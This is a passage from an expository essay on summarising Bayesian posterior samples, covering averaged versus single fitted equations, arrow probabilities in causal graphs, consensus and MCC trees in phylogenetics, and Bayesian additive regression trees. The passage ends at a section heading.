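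Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, worked out when the true equation can be recovered. They drew two equations from the prior, used them to generate datasets of 25 to 400 points with varying amounts of noise, and predicted new points with the top equation. No method can have a typical error smaller than the noise in the new points. The top equation reached this limit when the noise was low, because it was the true equation, and when the noise was high, because almost any equation then predicts equally well. Its error exceeded the limit only at intermediate noise levels, mostly in the smaller datasets.

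Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues did not compare the averaged prediction with the top equation's, though they note that averaging gives the best possible predictions in principle. Averaging could have noticeably improved on the top equation only in that intermediate range, because the top equation was already at the limit elsewhere.

To find where the true equation disappears, they compared its score with the score of a constant. The true equation fits better but costs more to write. As the noise grows, its advantage in fit shrinks while its extra cost stays the same. The two scores are equal, on average, when the standard deviation of the noise is

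s = √(V / (e^c − 1)), where c = (2Δ + (k − 1) ln N) / N

Here V is the variance of the true equation's output over the range of inputs, Δ is the number of nats by which the prior favours the constant, and k is the number of constants in the true equation. If V is 1, Δ is 10 and k is 3, then s is about 1.7 with 100 data points, so the true equation survives until the noise is 1.7 times as large as the variation it is supposed to explain. With 400 points, s is about 3.5.

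Above this noise level, no method can identify the true equation from the data alone, because the constant describes the same data more concisely. The formula gives an upper limit, since a third equation may beat the true one at a lower noise level. In simulations with one of the two equations and 100 points, other equations began to beat the true one on some datasets when the noise reached about 0.6, and above 2 the true equation lost on nearly all datasets.

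Around the transition, many different equations have similar scores. Statisticians call this a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses to a crime contradict each other. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo say that when the true equation is recoverable, the equations with scores close to the best are all similar to it, so they add little. Near the transition, they are diverse and describe the same data in incompatible ways. The averaging gap (the distance between readable theories and their average) is therefore widest where averaging can help most. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo report that this seems to be the norm with real data.

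### How much one theory can cost

The mixture has a guarantee about code length that the top theory lacks. Code length is the total number of bits needed to record the data using a forecaster's probabilities. An outcome given probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a forecaster that often gives low probabilities to what happens needs a long code.

Suppose that a theory H takes K bits to describe and has prior weight 2^(−K). The mixture gives the data the probability

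M(D) = Σ P(H′) × P(D | H′)

None of the terms in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the single term for H:

M(D) ≥ 2^(−K) × P(D | H)

Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives

−log₂ M(D) ≤ −log₂ P(D | H) + K

The mixture's code is at most K bits longer than the code of any K-bit theory in it, however much data there is. M(D) is also the product of the probabilities the mixture gives to each observation in turn, updating its weights after each one, so the K-bit limit includes the extra bits it uses while it is still learning. With 1,000 observations, the mixture uses an average of at most 0.02 bits more per observation than the best 20-bit theory. The derivation does not assume that any of the theories is true.

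If H is true and the outcomes are yes or no, the bound also limits the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones. Their expected sum over all future observations is at most K × ln 2 / 2, which is 6.9 for K = 20.

Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, compared the mixture with a forecaster who always uses the theory that currently has the most weight. Both converge on the truth, but the mixture's total error grows at most in proportion to K, while the forecaster's can grow in proportion to 2^K, which is about a million when K = 20. Poland and Hutter proved that this exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable, even if every theory describes a coin with a fixed bias.

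Suppose there are 2^20 such theories, each 20 bits long. One assigns heads a probability of 1/2. The others assign it 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before. If the coin is in fact fair, the share of heads after n tosses will typically differ from 1/2 by about 1/(2√n). When the share is too high, the theory with the most weight is the one whose bias best matches this chance excess. But almost all the theories are so close to fair that no feasible number of tosses could distinguish them, and their combined weight keeps the mixture's prediction very near 1/2.

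More tosses eventually refute each biased coin, but another with a slightly smaller bias then becomes the top theory. By a rough calculation, the total squared error from following the top theory eventually reaches about 175,000, but after a billion tosses it would still be less than 3. The theorem establishes that following the top theory has no general guarantee like the mixture's, but in this example most of the error would take longer than a human lifetime to accumulate.

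The gap disappears if the prior gives less weight to theories that make finer distinctions. Suppose a coin with a bias of 2^(−k) takes k more bits to encode than the fair coin, so its prior weight is 2^(−k) times the fair coin's. To overtake the fair coin, it must make the observed tosses 2^k times as probable as the fair coin does. If the coin is fair, the chance that this ever happens is at most 2^(−k), so the total error from all the biased coins is small. Poland and Hutter likewise proved that for some important classes of coin models the top theory does about as well as the mixture. The gap also disappears when one theory has nearly all the weight, or when the theories that share the weight make the same predictions.

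The machine scientist treats 0.5001x and 0.5002x as one equation, θx, and fits the constant, which avoids the worst of the problem in the coin example. Equations of different forms still compete, as Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found near the transition.

### Two samplers, and averages that failed

PySIPS, the program in Bomarito and Leser's *Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling* (2025), gave the user 2,000 equations. It starts from random equations and gradually increases the influence of the data. At each stage it copies the equations that fit well, drops many that do not, and makes random changes to the copies. Bomarito and Leser tested it on twelve difficult physics formulas from a benchmark based on Richard Feynman's lectures, with 500 training points each and noise equal to 10 per cent of the typical value.

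A user who wants one equation has to choose it from the 2,000. Bomarito and Leser compared three choices: the equation with the best training score, the one that did best on extra data held back from training, and the one that appeared most often in the sample. The most frequent equation worked best, even though finding it required no extra data. On many of the problems, it predicted nearly as well as the best of all 2,000 equations, which nobody could have identified without the test data. This is a good reason to sample the posterior even if the user intends to read only one equation.

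*Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (Boussif, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2026) presents ERRLESS, a neural network trained to generate equations in proportion to their posterior weight. Bengio is a co-author, and the training method comes from GFlowNets, which the Scientist AI proposal also plans to build on. Once trained, the network can generate as many equations as the user wants. On 116 Feynman formulas, ERRLESS scored 0.924 out of 1 on a summary of predictive accuracy, compared with 0.702 for an earlier Bayesian method. On twelve harder datasets, mostly without a known formula, it scored 0.350, while XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees, scored 0.625. Short equations may fit much of the world poorly, whether they are read singly or averaged.

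Boussif and colleagues also compare single equations with averages. They used seven simple formulas with 20 noisy training points each, and tested the predictions over a wider range of inputs than the training data covered. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean of the test values. Each figure is the median of ten runs.

| True formula | ERRLESS, best equation | ERRLESS, average | PySIPS, best equation | PySIPS, average |
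|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√(1 − x²) | 0.101 | −0.232 | 0.532 | −8.9 × 10^53 |
| 2.37x + 3.02 | 0.969 | 0.760 | 0.974 | 0.349 |
| 4.567 exp(x) + y | 0.976 | 0.978 | 1.000 | −1.5 × 10^91 |
| sin(y + 2.5x) | −0.607 | −5.708 | 0.999 | −70.162 |
| sin(x) cos(y) | −2.275 | −11.055 | 0.401 | −1.5 × 10^272 |
| √(x² + y²) | 0.993 | −9.387 | 0.815 | −∞ |
| x + sin(5.5x) | −0.799 | −2.230 | 0.323 | −2.8 × 10^38 |

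Boussif and colleagues emphasise that the ERRLESS average beats the PySIPS average on every formula. But the average did worse than the single best equation in thirteen of the fourteen comparisons and was often useless.

They trace the collapse of the PySIPS average to a minority of sampled equations whose predictions become enormous outside the training range. If 999 equations predict 2 and one predicts a million, the average is about 1,002, which is far from what any of them predicts.

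This does not contradict the code-length bound, which applies to the probabilities the mixture assigns, not to the mean of its predictions. Boussif and colleagues also scored the probabilities, and by that measure PySIPS did better than ERRLESS on all seven formulas, including those where its mean was off by hundreds of orders of magnitude. One wild equation in a thousand takes only a thousandth of the probability away from the others, but it can move the mean by any amount. The median of the predictions would have been 2, but a user who received only the mean would have a very poor summary of a reasonably good mixture.

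The experiment used only seven formulas, and both programs only approximate the posterior, so some of the wild equations may have had more weight than the exact posterior would give them. The true formulas were also short, which favors a search for one short equation. Still, the experiment undermines the idea that averaging is the safe choice whenever the top equation is uncertain. The 2023 simulations, where the top equation did well, tested predictions on the same range of inputs as the training data. Outside that range, the data may not constrain an equation that fits well inside it.

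### Different forms and different predictions

A sample of 2,000 equations may contain far fewer than 2,000 different theories. Bomarito and Leser's program simplifies equations before comparing them, but it misses some equivalences. For example, it counts θ₀(1 + θ₁) and θ₀ + θ₁ as two equations, although each amounts to a single adjustable number.

Duplicates of this kind inflate the effective number of hypotheses and can mislead someone who reads only the most frequent equation. Suppose one function appears in ten forms with 3 per cent of the sample each, while another appears in a single form with 5 per cent. The most frequent equation expresses the second function, though the first has six times as much weight. Adding up the weights of all the equations that express the same function avoids this. Someone who wants to anticipate the mixture then has to read only one form of each function.

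Even equations that express different functions may give nearly the same predictions where there are data. In a demonstration, Bomarito and Leser generated 25 noisy points from a bell-shaped curve and allowed the program to use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it could not write the true formula. Nearly all of the 2,000 sampled equations followed the same path over most of the range. A person could learn that path from a graph without studying the equations. Bomarito and Leser suggest predicting cautiously where the equations diverge, and using those places to decide where more measurements would help.

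The equations people need to survey are those that fit the data about equally well but imply different answers to a question they might ask. Boussif and colleagues give an example from relativity in which the true formula was ρ₀/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the speed of an object and c is the speed of light, and the best equation ERRLESS found was ρ₀/cos(v/c). The two differ by about 0.15 per cent at 30 per cent of the speed of light and by 30 per cent at 90 per cent. As v approaches c, the true value grows without limit while the other stays below 1.9ρ₀. Whether a reader needs to know about both equations depends on how fast the objects she cares about are moving.

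In another case, the true formula was Planck's expression for the average energy of an oscillator, but the prior strongly favoured a much shorter one, temperature times Boltzmann's constant. The shorter formula is the classical result, which fails at low temperatures, yet it had an R² of 0.99 on the test data. Its weight as the top theory and its accuracy on the test set would both encourage a user to overlook quantum effects.

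Sometimes people know what should happen outside the data and can use this to remove disagreements. Fox and colleagues ran the machine scientist on a century-old kind of dataset, measurements of how much nitrogen sticks to mica at different pressures. At zero pressure no gas should stick to the surface, but only 37 per cent of the equations it generated passed an automatic check for this. Only 67 per cent passed a second check, that the amount of gas should not rise infinitely steeply from zero. (A check that ran out of time counted as a failure.)

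Fox and colleagues then added penalties for breaking these rules to the prior. They found that rejecting every offending equation made the search worse, because the search often has to pass through bad equations to get from one good one to another. Milder penalties could improve the search and make the results more physically sensible, but they could also be a hindrance when the rules did not suit the dataset. Such penalties help only with questions that have known answers, such as how much gas sticks at zero pressure. Where the answer is unknown, the sampled equations can still disagree, and a user who looks only at the average and not at the spread will miss the disagreement.

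## Causal graphs and evolutionary trees: summaries built from the probability of each part

Researchers who study causes or evolution work with hypotheses that are diagrams, which can't be averaged the way the outputs of equations can. They usually report the probability that a causal graph contains a particular arrow, or that an evolutionary tree groups certain species together. A reader can understand each probability without looking at a whole graph or tree, but combining the most probable parts can produce a diagram that matches no hypothesis in the posterior.

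### Drawing graphs in proportion to their weight

A causal graph whose arrows never form a loop is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The probability of each variable depends only on its parents, which are the variables with arrows pointing to it:

P(X₁, …, X_d) = Π P(X_k | parents of X_k)

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) with five variables is easy to read, but there are 29,281 possible DAGs of that size. With ten variables there are about 4.18 × 10^18, according to *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026).

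In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) trained a GFlowNet to generate DAGs in proportion to their posterior weight. The Scientist AI proposal plans to build on this kind of sampler. The GFlowNet starts with the variables and no arrows. At each step it either stops or adds one arrow, and a filter blocks any arrow that is already there or would close a loop. The score of a finished graph G is its prior times its likelihood, R(G) = P(G) × P(D | G).

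There are only three DAGs on two variables. Suppose the graph with no arrow has weight 0.2, a→b has 0.5 and b→a has 0.3. The network should stop immediately with probability 0.2, add a→b with probability 0.5 and add b→a with probability 0.3. After adding either arrow it must stop, because adding the other would create a cycle.

Larger graphs are harder because the same graph can arise in many ways. The network can add k arrows in k! different orders, so a naive sampler would produce graphs with many arrows too often. Deleu and colleagues correct for this with a condition on every pair of graphs G and G′, where G′ is G with one more arrow:

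R(G′) × P_B(G | G′) × P(stop | G) = R(G) × P(G′ | G) × P(stop | G′)

P_B(G | G′) is the probability of getting G by deleting a random arrow from G′, which is 1/k if G′ has k arrows. In the two-variable example, with a→b as G′, both sides of the condition equal 0.1. If the condition holds for every pair, the network generates each graph with probability exactly proportional to its score. Training shrinks the difference between the two sides on pairs of graphs that the network visits. This requires only the ratio of the two scores, which takes little computation because a new arrow changes the term for just one variable.

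To test the sampler, Deleu and colleagues created 20 random networks with five variables, generated 100 data points from each, and scored all 29,281 DAGs to get the exact posterior. They then compared the exact and estimated probabilities of every arrow and of every path, meaning a chain of arrows from one variable to another. The estimates were strongly correlated with the exact values. But two posteriors can give every arrow the same probability and still differ in which arrows occur together. Comparing paths partly checks for this, since a path may need several arrows at once. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes* applies a stricter test to graphs with five variables, measuring the distance between whole distributions, and *gfnx* (2025), a software library, includes a benchmark with exact posteriors. Scoring every graph is not feasible for much larger problems, since ten variables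 would take about 130 years at a billion graphs a second.

The results on real data were weaker. Deleu and colleagues used measurements of 11 proteins in 853 immune cells and compared the sampled graphs with a reference graph of 17 arrows proposed by biologists. They scored how well the arrow probabilities separated the arrows in the reference graph from other possible arrows, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Their sampler scored 0.541, and the six rival methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548. The sampler scored 0.700 when they added data from experiments that disturbed particular proteins. An exact calculation by other researchers had scored 0.816, but it gave only the probability of each arrow, not a distribution over graphs. The reference graph may be incomplete, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a method approximated the posterior badly.

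A sampler can also score well on these measures while representing the posterior poorly. BCD Nets, a rival method, produced only two distinct graphs in 1,000 samples from the protein data. Its graphs were closer to the reference than any other method's, partly because they had only about four arrows and so fewer wrong ones. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) addresses a related failure in which a GFlowNet keeps returning to a few high-scoring regions and misses the others.

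In other recent work, each hypothesis specifies more than the arrows. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis, describes networks that sample both the arrows and the numbers attached to each causal relationship. *SVI-DAG* (2026) approximates the posterior differently and uses neural networks to predict each variable from its parents. A person can still read the arrows in such a graph, but not the rule that relates each variable to its parents.

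### The probability of an arrow

Nir Friedman and Daphne Koller argued in 2003 that, when data are limited, researchers should report the probability of a feature of the graph instead of reading the feature off the top theory. For an arrow, this probability is the total weight of the graphs that contain it:

P(a→b | D) = Σ P(G | D), summed over the graphs G that contain a→b

A sampler estimates the probability of each arrow as the share of sampled graphs that contain it. For ten variables, this summary replaces 4.18 × 10^18 graphs with 90 numbers, one for each possible arrow.

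A biologist who wants to know only whether one protein directly affects another needs only the probability of the arrow from the first to the second. *Bayesian causal discovery* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to trust that probability by showing that Bayesian methods are optimal for detecting arrows under a standard that weighs missed arrows against false alarms.

But arrow probabilities can mislead her about direction. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents* explains that graphs implying the same independences can't be told apart by observation alone. For example, a and c are independent once b is known under a→b→c, under c→b→a, and when b causes both a and c. The scoring rule that Deleu and colleagues used on the cells gives all three graphs the same weight.

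Suppose that two proteins are certainly linked, but the data do not show which one affects the other. Each direction has a probability of 0.5. A biologist who looks up only a→b may conclude that the link itself is in doubt. Adding the probabilities of the two directions corrects this. A graph cannot contain both arrows, so the sum, which is 1 here, is the probability of a link in either direction.

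### Three arrows that cannot all be true

Other mistakes cannot be corrected from the arrow probabilities at all. Suppose that the posterior contains three chains, each with a weight of 1/3.

| Hypothesis | Contains a→b | Contains b→c | Contains c→a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a→b→c | yes | yes | no |
| b→c→a | no | yes | yes |
| c→a→b | yes | no | yes |
| Probability of the arrow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The arrows a→b, b→c and c→a each have a probability above one half, so a graph that includes every such arrow contains the loop a→b→c→a. No hypothesis contains this loop, because a DAG cannot have loops.

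The loop is the best diagram by one reasonable measure, the average number of arrows that a diagram wrongly includes or leaves out. It always has exactly one error, since the true graph contains two of its three arrows. Any one of the chains has no errors a third of the time and two errors otherwise, an average of 4/3. The caretaker's best rule for predicting the alarm was likewise one she knew to be false. But her rule was only for making predictions, whereas people read a causal graph to learn what would happen if they changed something, and the loop is a poor guide to that. According to the loop, changing a would affect c by way of b. This is true in only one of the three chains, so its probability is 1/3.

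Multiplying the arrow probabilities gives the wrong probabilities for combinations of arrows. The product is 4/9 for a→b and b→c together, when the correct figure is 1/3, and 8/27 for all three arrows, when the correct figure is zero. If a program drew each arrow independently with a probability of 2/3, about 30 per cent of its graphs would be loops, and only 44 per cent would be one of the three chains.

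*Amortized Bayesian Causal Discovery of Extended Factor Graphs* (2026) describes a method that can sample the links in its graphs either independently or from a joint distribution. The independent version is simpler, and a table of link probabilities describes it completely, but only because this version cannot represent a posterior in which some links tend to appear together. The table may therefore be an inaccurate summary of the real posterior, even though it describes the approximation accurately.

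A higher threshold would prevent loops. Every DAG lacks at least one arrow from any possible loop, so in a loop of k arrows, the arrows' probabilities of being absent must add up to at least 1. At least one arrow must therefore have a probability of 1 − 1/k or less. With three variables, keeping only arrows with probability above 2/3 rules out every loop. The threshold rises to 0.9 with ten variables and 0.99 with a hundred. At 0.99, the diagram would omit many arrows that are probably real.

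The three chains are an artificial posterior, since observations alone would not favour each chain over its equivalents. If we include the equivalents, there are nine graphs with equal weight, and each of the six possible arrows appears in three of them, so every arrow has a probability of 1/3. A diagram of only the arrows with probability above one half would be empty, although each of the nine graphs has two arrows. The same rule can therefore include too many arrows or too few, depending on how the weight is distributed.

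### Why the majority clades always make a tree

Biologists have a version of this problem in which the majority rule works. They compare DNA from several species, or from samples of a virus, to infer how the lineages split from common ancestors. In a rooted binary tree, each split produces two branches, and all the species in the study that descend from the same split form a clade. A tree of mammals might have a clade containing humans and chimpanzees, inside a larger one that also contains gorillas.

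A tree with n species has 2n − 1 places where another species could join, counting a place above the root. Two species make one tree, a third can join it in three places, a fourth in five, and so on. The number of trees for ten species is therefore

3 × 5 × 7 × 9 × 11 × 13 × 15 × 17 = 34,459,425

Twenty species have about 8.2 × 10^21 possible rooted trees. Programs such as BEAST explore these trees with a random walk, much like the machine scientist's walk among equations, and save thousands of the trees they visit. In *Accurate Bayesian phylogenetic point estimation using a tree distribution*, Berling, Klawitter and colleagues (2025) simulated evolution on known trees and then ran BEAST on the resulting DNA sequences. With 50 species, a sample of 30,000 trees contained the true tree in only 3.5 per cent of runs. On large problems nearly every sampled tree is unique, so nobody can identify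 the most probable tree by counting how often each one appears.

Clades recur across sampled trees often enough that we can estimate their probabilities by counting. If humans and chimpanzees form a clade in 9,200 of 10,000 sampled trees, that clade has a probability of about 0.92. The majority-rule consensus tree contains every clade with a probability above one half.

Clades that each appear in more than half the trees always fit together in a single tree. Suppose one clade appears in 60 per cent of the trees and another in 55 per cent. The percentages add up to 115, so at least 15 per cent of the trees must contain both. Similarly, any two majority clades appear together in at least one tree. Two clades in the same tree are either nested, as the clade of humans and chimpanzees is nested within the apes, or have no species in common. So no two majority clades partly overlap, and a collection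 of groups with that property always forms a tree.

As with clades, any two arrows with probabilities above one half must appear together in some graph. A set of clades can conflict only if two of them conflict, so checking every pair is enough. That check can fail for arrows, as in the three chains, where any two of the arrows are compatible but all three together are not.

A threshold of one half also minimises the expected number of errors. Including a clade with probability p adds, on average, 1 − p wrong clades to the diagram, and leaving it out adds p missing ones, so including it is better exactly when p is above one half. Berling and colleagues credit this defence of the consensus tree to a 2008 paper by Holder, Sukumaran and Lewis. Minimising expected errors also led to the loop in the causal example, but with clades it always gives a possible tree.

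The consensus tree may still not match any sampled tree. For example, a sample of six species, A to F, might contain three equally common trees in which A, B, C and D always form a clade. One tree has the pairs AB and CD, another has AB and EF, and the last has CD and EF. Each pair has a probability of 2/3, as in the causal example, so the consensus tree contains all three pairs, but no sampled tree does. According to *summarizing trees*, a help page for the program BEAST, the consensus tree can have a relatively low probability while many of its features have high ones.

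### Choosing one tree to publish

The consensus tree often leaves too much unresolved. *HIPSTR* (Baele, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) analysed 516 Ebola genomes from an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A fully resolved tree of that size has 514 clades besides the one containing every sample, but only 177 clades had a probability of at least one half. A majority-rule tree would therefore leave about two thirds of the branching unresolved, making it hard to show when lineages separated or how the virus moved between places.

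Users of BEAST have therefore usually published the maximum clade credibility (MCC) tree. To find it, the program multiplies together the probabilities of all the clades in each sampled tree and picks the tree with the largest product. This guarantees that the published tree is one the program sampled, but the restriction has a serious drawback, which Berling and colleagues illustrate with a sample of seven trees on five species. All seven trees group A, B and C together but differ in other ways.

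| Other clades in the tree | Times sampled | Product of clade probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| AB and DE | 3 | 3/7 × 3/7 = 9/49 |
| BC and ABCD | 2 | 4/7 × 2/7 = 8/49 |
| BC and ABCE | 2 | 4/7 × 2/7 = 8/49 |
| BC and DE | 0 | 4/7 × 3/7 = 12/49 |

The MCC tree is the one with AB and DE, which is also the most frequent tree. It pairs A with B, although four of the seven trees pair B with C. The tree with BC and DE has a larger product, but the MCC method cannot choose it because it is not in the sample.

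Berling and colleagues propose choosing from a conditional clade distribution (CCD), which builds new trees by recombining parts of the sampled ones. One version starts with all the species and splits them into two groups, with a probability equal to the share of sampled trees that have that split. It then divides each group in the same way until every species is on its own. In the example, the species split into ABC and DE with probability 3/7, and ABC splits into A and BC with probability 4/7, so the unsampled tree has a probability of 12/49. A simpler version, CCD0, uses the frequencies of clades instead of splits, and allows splits that never occurred in the sample as long as both resulting clades did.

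Berling and colleagues measured how many clades each summary tree got wrong in simulations with up to 400 species. The most probable tree under CCD0 did best at nearly every sample size, from 3 trees to 30,000. The MCC tree was always at least one percentage point worse than the best method. It also varied much more between repeated runs of the same analysis. With 1,000 trees kept from each of two runs, the two CCD0 trees differed by fewer than 10 clades, while the two MCC trees differed by five to ten times as many. Berling, Ochsner and colleagues (2025) also found that 20 runs on one real dataset gave considerably different MCC trees, and they proposed retiring the method. *On estimating the effective sample size of phylogenetic trees* (2026) likewise describes the CCD tree as more accurate and more precise than the MCC tree.

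HIPSTR, the method of Baele and colleagues, also combines subtrees from different sampled trees, but uses only splits that occurred in the sample. A variant, MrHIPSTR, includes every clade with a probability of at least one half. The table shows how many of these clades each method included.

| Dataset | Clades with probability of at least 1/2 | MCC | CCD0 | HIPSTR | MrHIPSTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
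| Ebola, 516 genomes | 177 | 160 | 177 | 176 | 177 |
| Ebola, 1,610 genomes | 634 | 587 | 634 | 633 | 634 |
| SARS-CoV-2, 3,959 genomes | 1,325 | 1,214 | 1,315 | 1,305 | 1,325 |
| SARS-CoV-2, 15,616 genomes | 3,980 | 3,693 | unfinished after 36 hours | 3,980 | 3,980 |

The omissions can affect what people conclude about an outbreak. In one part of the MCC tree for the 516 Ebola genomes, the virus moved from Mandima to Beni, back to Mandima and then to Beni again. The HIPSTR tree showed a single move from Mandima to Beni. An official who saw only the MCC tree might worry about repeated spread between the two health zones, which the better-supported HIPSTR tree does not show.

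CCD0 usually achieved the largest product of clade probabilities, and a later version of the software finished the largest dataset in nine hours. Baele and colleagues reply, in effect, that the product is the wrong target, because nobody draws conclusions from weakly supported clades. Maximising it can mean leaving out a clade with a probability of 0.55 to make room for several slightly better clades elsewhere. Their argument seems right for a reader who wants to rely on the well-supported parts, but it also implies that much of the published tree is there only to make the tree complete. In the 516-genome dataset, even the best summary trees had a median clade probability of only 0.28.

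### When the recombined tree falls between two peaks

The tree with BC and DE might be a real hypothesis that a small sample missed, or it might be impossible. A CCD assumes that the way one clade splits carries no information about how separate clades split. In the seven-tree example, DE appears only alongside AB and never alongside BC. If those seven trees are the whole posterior, the recombined tree has probability zero, but the CCD assigns it nearly a quarter of the weight.

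*Quantifying MCMC Exploration of Phylogenetic Tree Space* (2014) found this kind of error in real datasets whose posteriors had several separate peaks (groups of similar trees with high probability). The calculation gave too little probability to trees within the peaks and too much to trees between them. On one dataset, it gave more than 1 per cent each to some very unlikely trees between the peaks. The method did well on most posteriors without separate peaks. Berling and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations did not include posteriors with several peaks, so the good results for CCD0 may not extend to such posteriors.

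A method can also be good at choosing one tree and bad at describing the uncertainty around it. Klawitter and Drummond (2026), in *Bayesian credible sets for phylogenetic tree topologies*, tested this with credible sets, such as a 95 per cent set of trees that together hold 95 per cent of the posterior weight. If the probabilities are right, the true tree should fall inside that set in about 95 per cent of simulations, and the same should hold at other percentages. CCD0 failed this test on all six of their simulated datasets, apparently because it spreads the weight too evenly. The version based on splits did well on three and had smaller errors than CCD0 on the others.

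The traditional way to build a credible set is to rank the sampled trees by frequency and add them until they make up 95 per cent of the sample. This method fails when every tree is unique. With 10,000 sampled trees, it could assign a probability to the true tree in only about 10 per cent of the runs with 40 or 50 species, and in none of the runs with more species. Klawitter and Drummond instead sample trees from a CCD, calculate the probability of each one, and find the cut-off that 95 per cent of them exceed. The credible set contains every tree above that cut-off.

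A credible set of this kind may contain far too many trees to list, but a person can still use it to check a particular tree. Klawitter and Drummond compared two models of how 161 Indo-European languages evolved, one with gradual change and one that also allowed abrupt change. The models' best trees differed in some of their groupings, but each tree was well inside the other model's credible set, so the difference was not significant.

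Remco Bouckaert's DensiTree program draws thousands of sampled trees on top of one another in faint lines. Where the trees agree, the lines build up into a dark, clear branch, and where they disagree, the lines blur. The picture shows at a glance which parts of the tree are uncertain, including splits whose order is clear but whose dates are not. It is less helpful for seeing which arrangements occur together. If the trees disagree about both the left and right sides, the overlay shows two blurs, and a viewer may be unable to tell whether the arrangement on the left determines the one on the right.

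### Two hundred claims at 0.99

A summary that gives the probability of each part separately usually does not determine the probability of the whole. Suppose that a tree contains 200 clades, each with a probability of 0.99. If they are independent, the probability that all of them are correct is

0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

If each of the 200 clades has a probability of 0.99 but their errors are not independent, the probability that the whole tree is right could be anywhere from 0 to 0.99. If the errors always occur together, there is a 99 per cent chance that all the clades are right and a 1 per cent chance that they are all wrong. If there are always exactly two errors, equally likely to fall on any of the clades, the whole tree is certain to be wrong.

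The expected number of errors is two even if the clades are not independent, because expected values always add. A reader can therefore use the clades' separate probabilities to estimate how many are wrong, but not to work out how likely the whole tree is to be right. This matters a great deal to someone whose conclusion depends on all 200 clades, though it may not matter to a biologist who wants to use only one.

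Philosophers know a version of this as the preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965. A careful author believes every claim in her book, but she writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Each belief seems reasonable, though they cannot all be true. Probabilities avoid the contradiction, since she can give each of 200 claims a probability of 0.99 and still think it likely that at least one is false. The contradiction returns when she turns each probability into a plain "yes". A diagram of all the arrows above some threshold does the same thing, because the reader sees only whether each arrow is present and not how probable it is.

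Groups of people can run into the same difficulty when they vote. Suppose a court of three judges must decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant did what it prohibited. One judge believes both, one believes only the first, and one believes only the second. A majority accepts each claim, but only one judge accepts both. Likewise, two of the three causal chains contain a→b, two contain b→c, and only one contains both.

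Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule would not solve the problem in general. They considered rules that accept any consistent set of opinions from each voter, count all voters equally, and treat every proposition the same way. When the propositions are logically connected, as in the court's case, no such rule can guarantee a collective view that is consistent and settles every question. The theorem also applies to a posterior sample, where each sampled graph or tree counts as one vote. Hypotheses with more weight are sampled more often, so they get more votes.

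Each tree summary avoids contradiction by giving up one of List and Pettit's requirements. The majority-rule tree is incomplete. If AB, AC and BC each have a probability of 1/3, it includes none of them and leaves the order of branching open, even though one of the three must be correct. The MCC tree is complete, but it follows a single voter, so it can contradict the majority on a particular clade. Reporting only the top theory has the same drawback. Readers of a causal graph or an evolutionary tree should know which compromise produced it, since a missing arrow might mean that the arrow is improbable or only that its probability was 0.49.

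Anyone who has the posterior sample can answer questions about combinations of arrows by counting. The share of sampled graphs that contain both a→b and b→c estimates the probability of the pair without assuming that the arrows are independent. But the person has to think of checking that pair. With ten variables there are 90 possible arrows, 4,005 pairs of arrows and 117,480 sets of three, and the 90 probabilities in the usual summary do not indicate which combinations to check.

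## Sums of small regression trees: replacing the posterior with a simpler model

A summary that gives the probability of each part leaves readers to work out how the parts combine. Another approach is to find a simpler model that makes nearly the same predictions as the mixture. Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) are a good test of this approach because each tree is small enough to read, but a single prediction can depend on 200,000 of them.

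### How BART makes a prediction

A regression tree predicts a number by asking yes-or-no questions. A tree for house prices might ask whether the median income in a district is above $60,000, then predict $700,000 if it is and $400,000 if it is not. The endpoints are called leaves, and each holds one number. Chipman, George and McCulloch (2008), in *BART*, add many trees together:

y = g₁(x) + g₂(x) + … + g_m(x) + noise

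Each g is a tree, and the number of trees, m, is 200 by default. A hypothesis here is the whole sum, along with the amount of noise. A single tree only makes a small adjustment to the sum of the other 199, so it is not a theory of house prices on its own.

The prior keeps the trees shallow. The probability that a tree asks a further question at depth d is

0.95 / (1 + d)²

The prior probability that a node splits is 0.95 at the top of the tree, 0.24 one level down and 0.11 two levels down. A tree therefore has two leaves with probability 55 per cent, three with probability 28 per cent, and five or more with probability 3 per cent. The prior also keeps the numbers in the leaves small. Chipman and colleagues rescale the data to run from −0.5 to 0.5, then give each leaf a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 / (2√m), where m is the number of trees. With 200 trees this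 is about 0.018, so a typical tree changes the prediction by less than 2 per cent of the data's range.

To sample from the posterior, the program starts with 200 trees that ask no questions and revises them one at a time. It subtracts the predictions of the other 199 trees from the data, then proposes a change to the remaining tree, such as adding, removing or altering a question. It is more likely to accept changes that help explain what is left over. After revising all 200 trees, it saves their sum as one draw. The estimate for a new input x is the average over K draws:

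f̂(x) = (1/K) × Σ f_k(x)

In their tests, Chipman and colleagues typically used 1,000 draws after a warm-up of 200. Each draw has 200 trees by default, so one prediction uses 200,000 trees. If the trees had the average size under the prior, they would have about half a million leaves in total. Many of the trees would be near-copies of each other, because the program makes only small changes to each tree between draws. In one demonstration, Chipman and colleagues kept 5,000 draws, for a total of a million trees.

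The large model's accuracy justifies its size. On 42 real datasets, the median error of BART with default settings was 5.5 per cent above that of the best method in each test, compared with about 20 per cent for a form of linear regression. Averaging is also safer for trees than for the fitted equations, some of which gave enormous predictions outside the training range, because a tree's prediction stays constant beyond its last threshold.

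### Why reading the trees does not help

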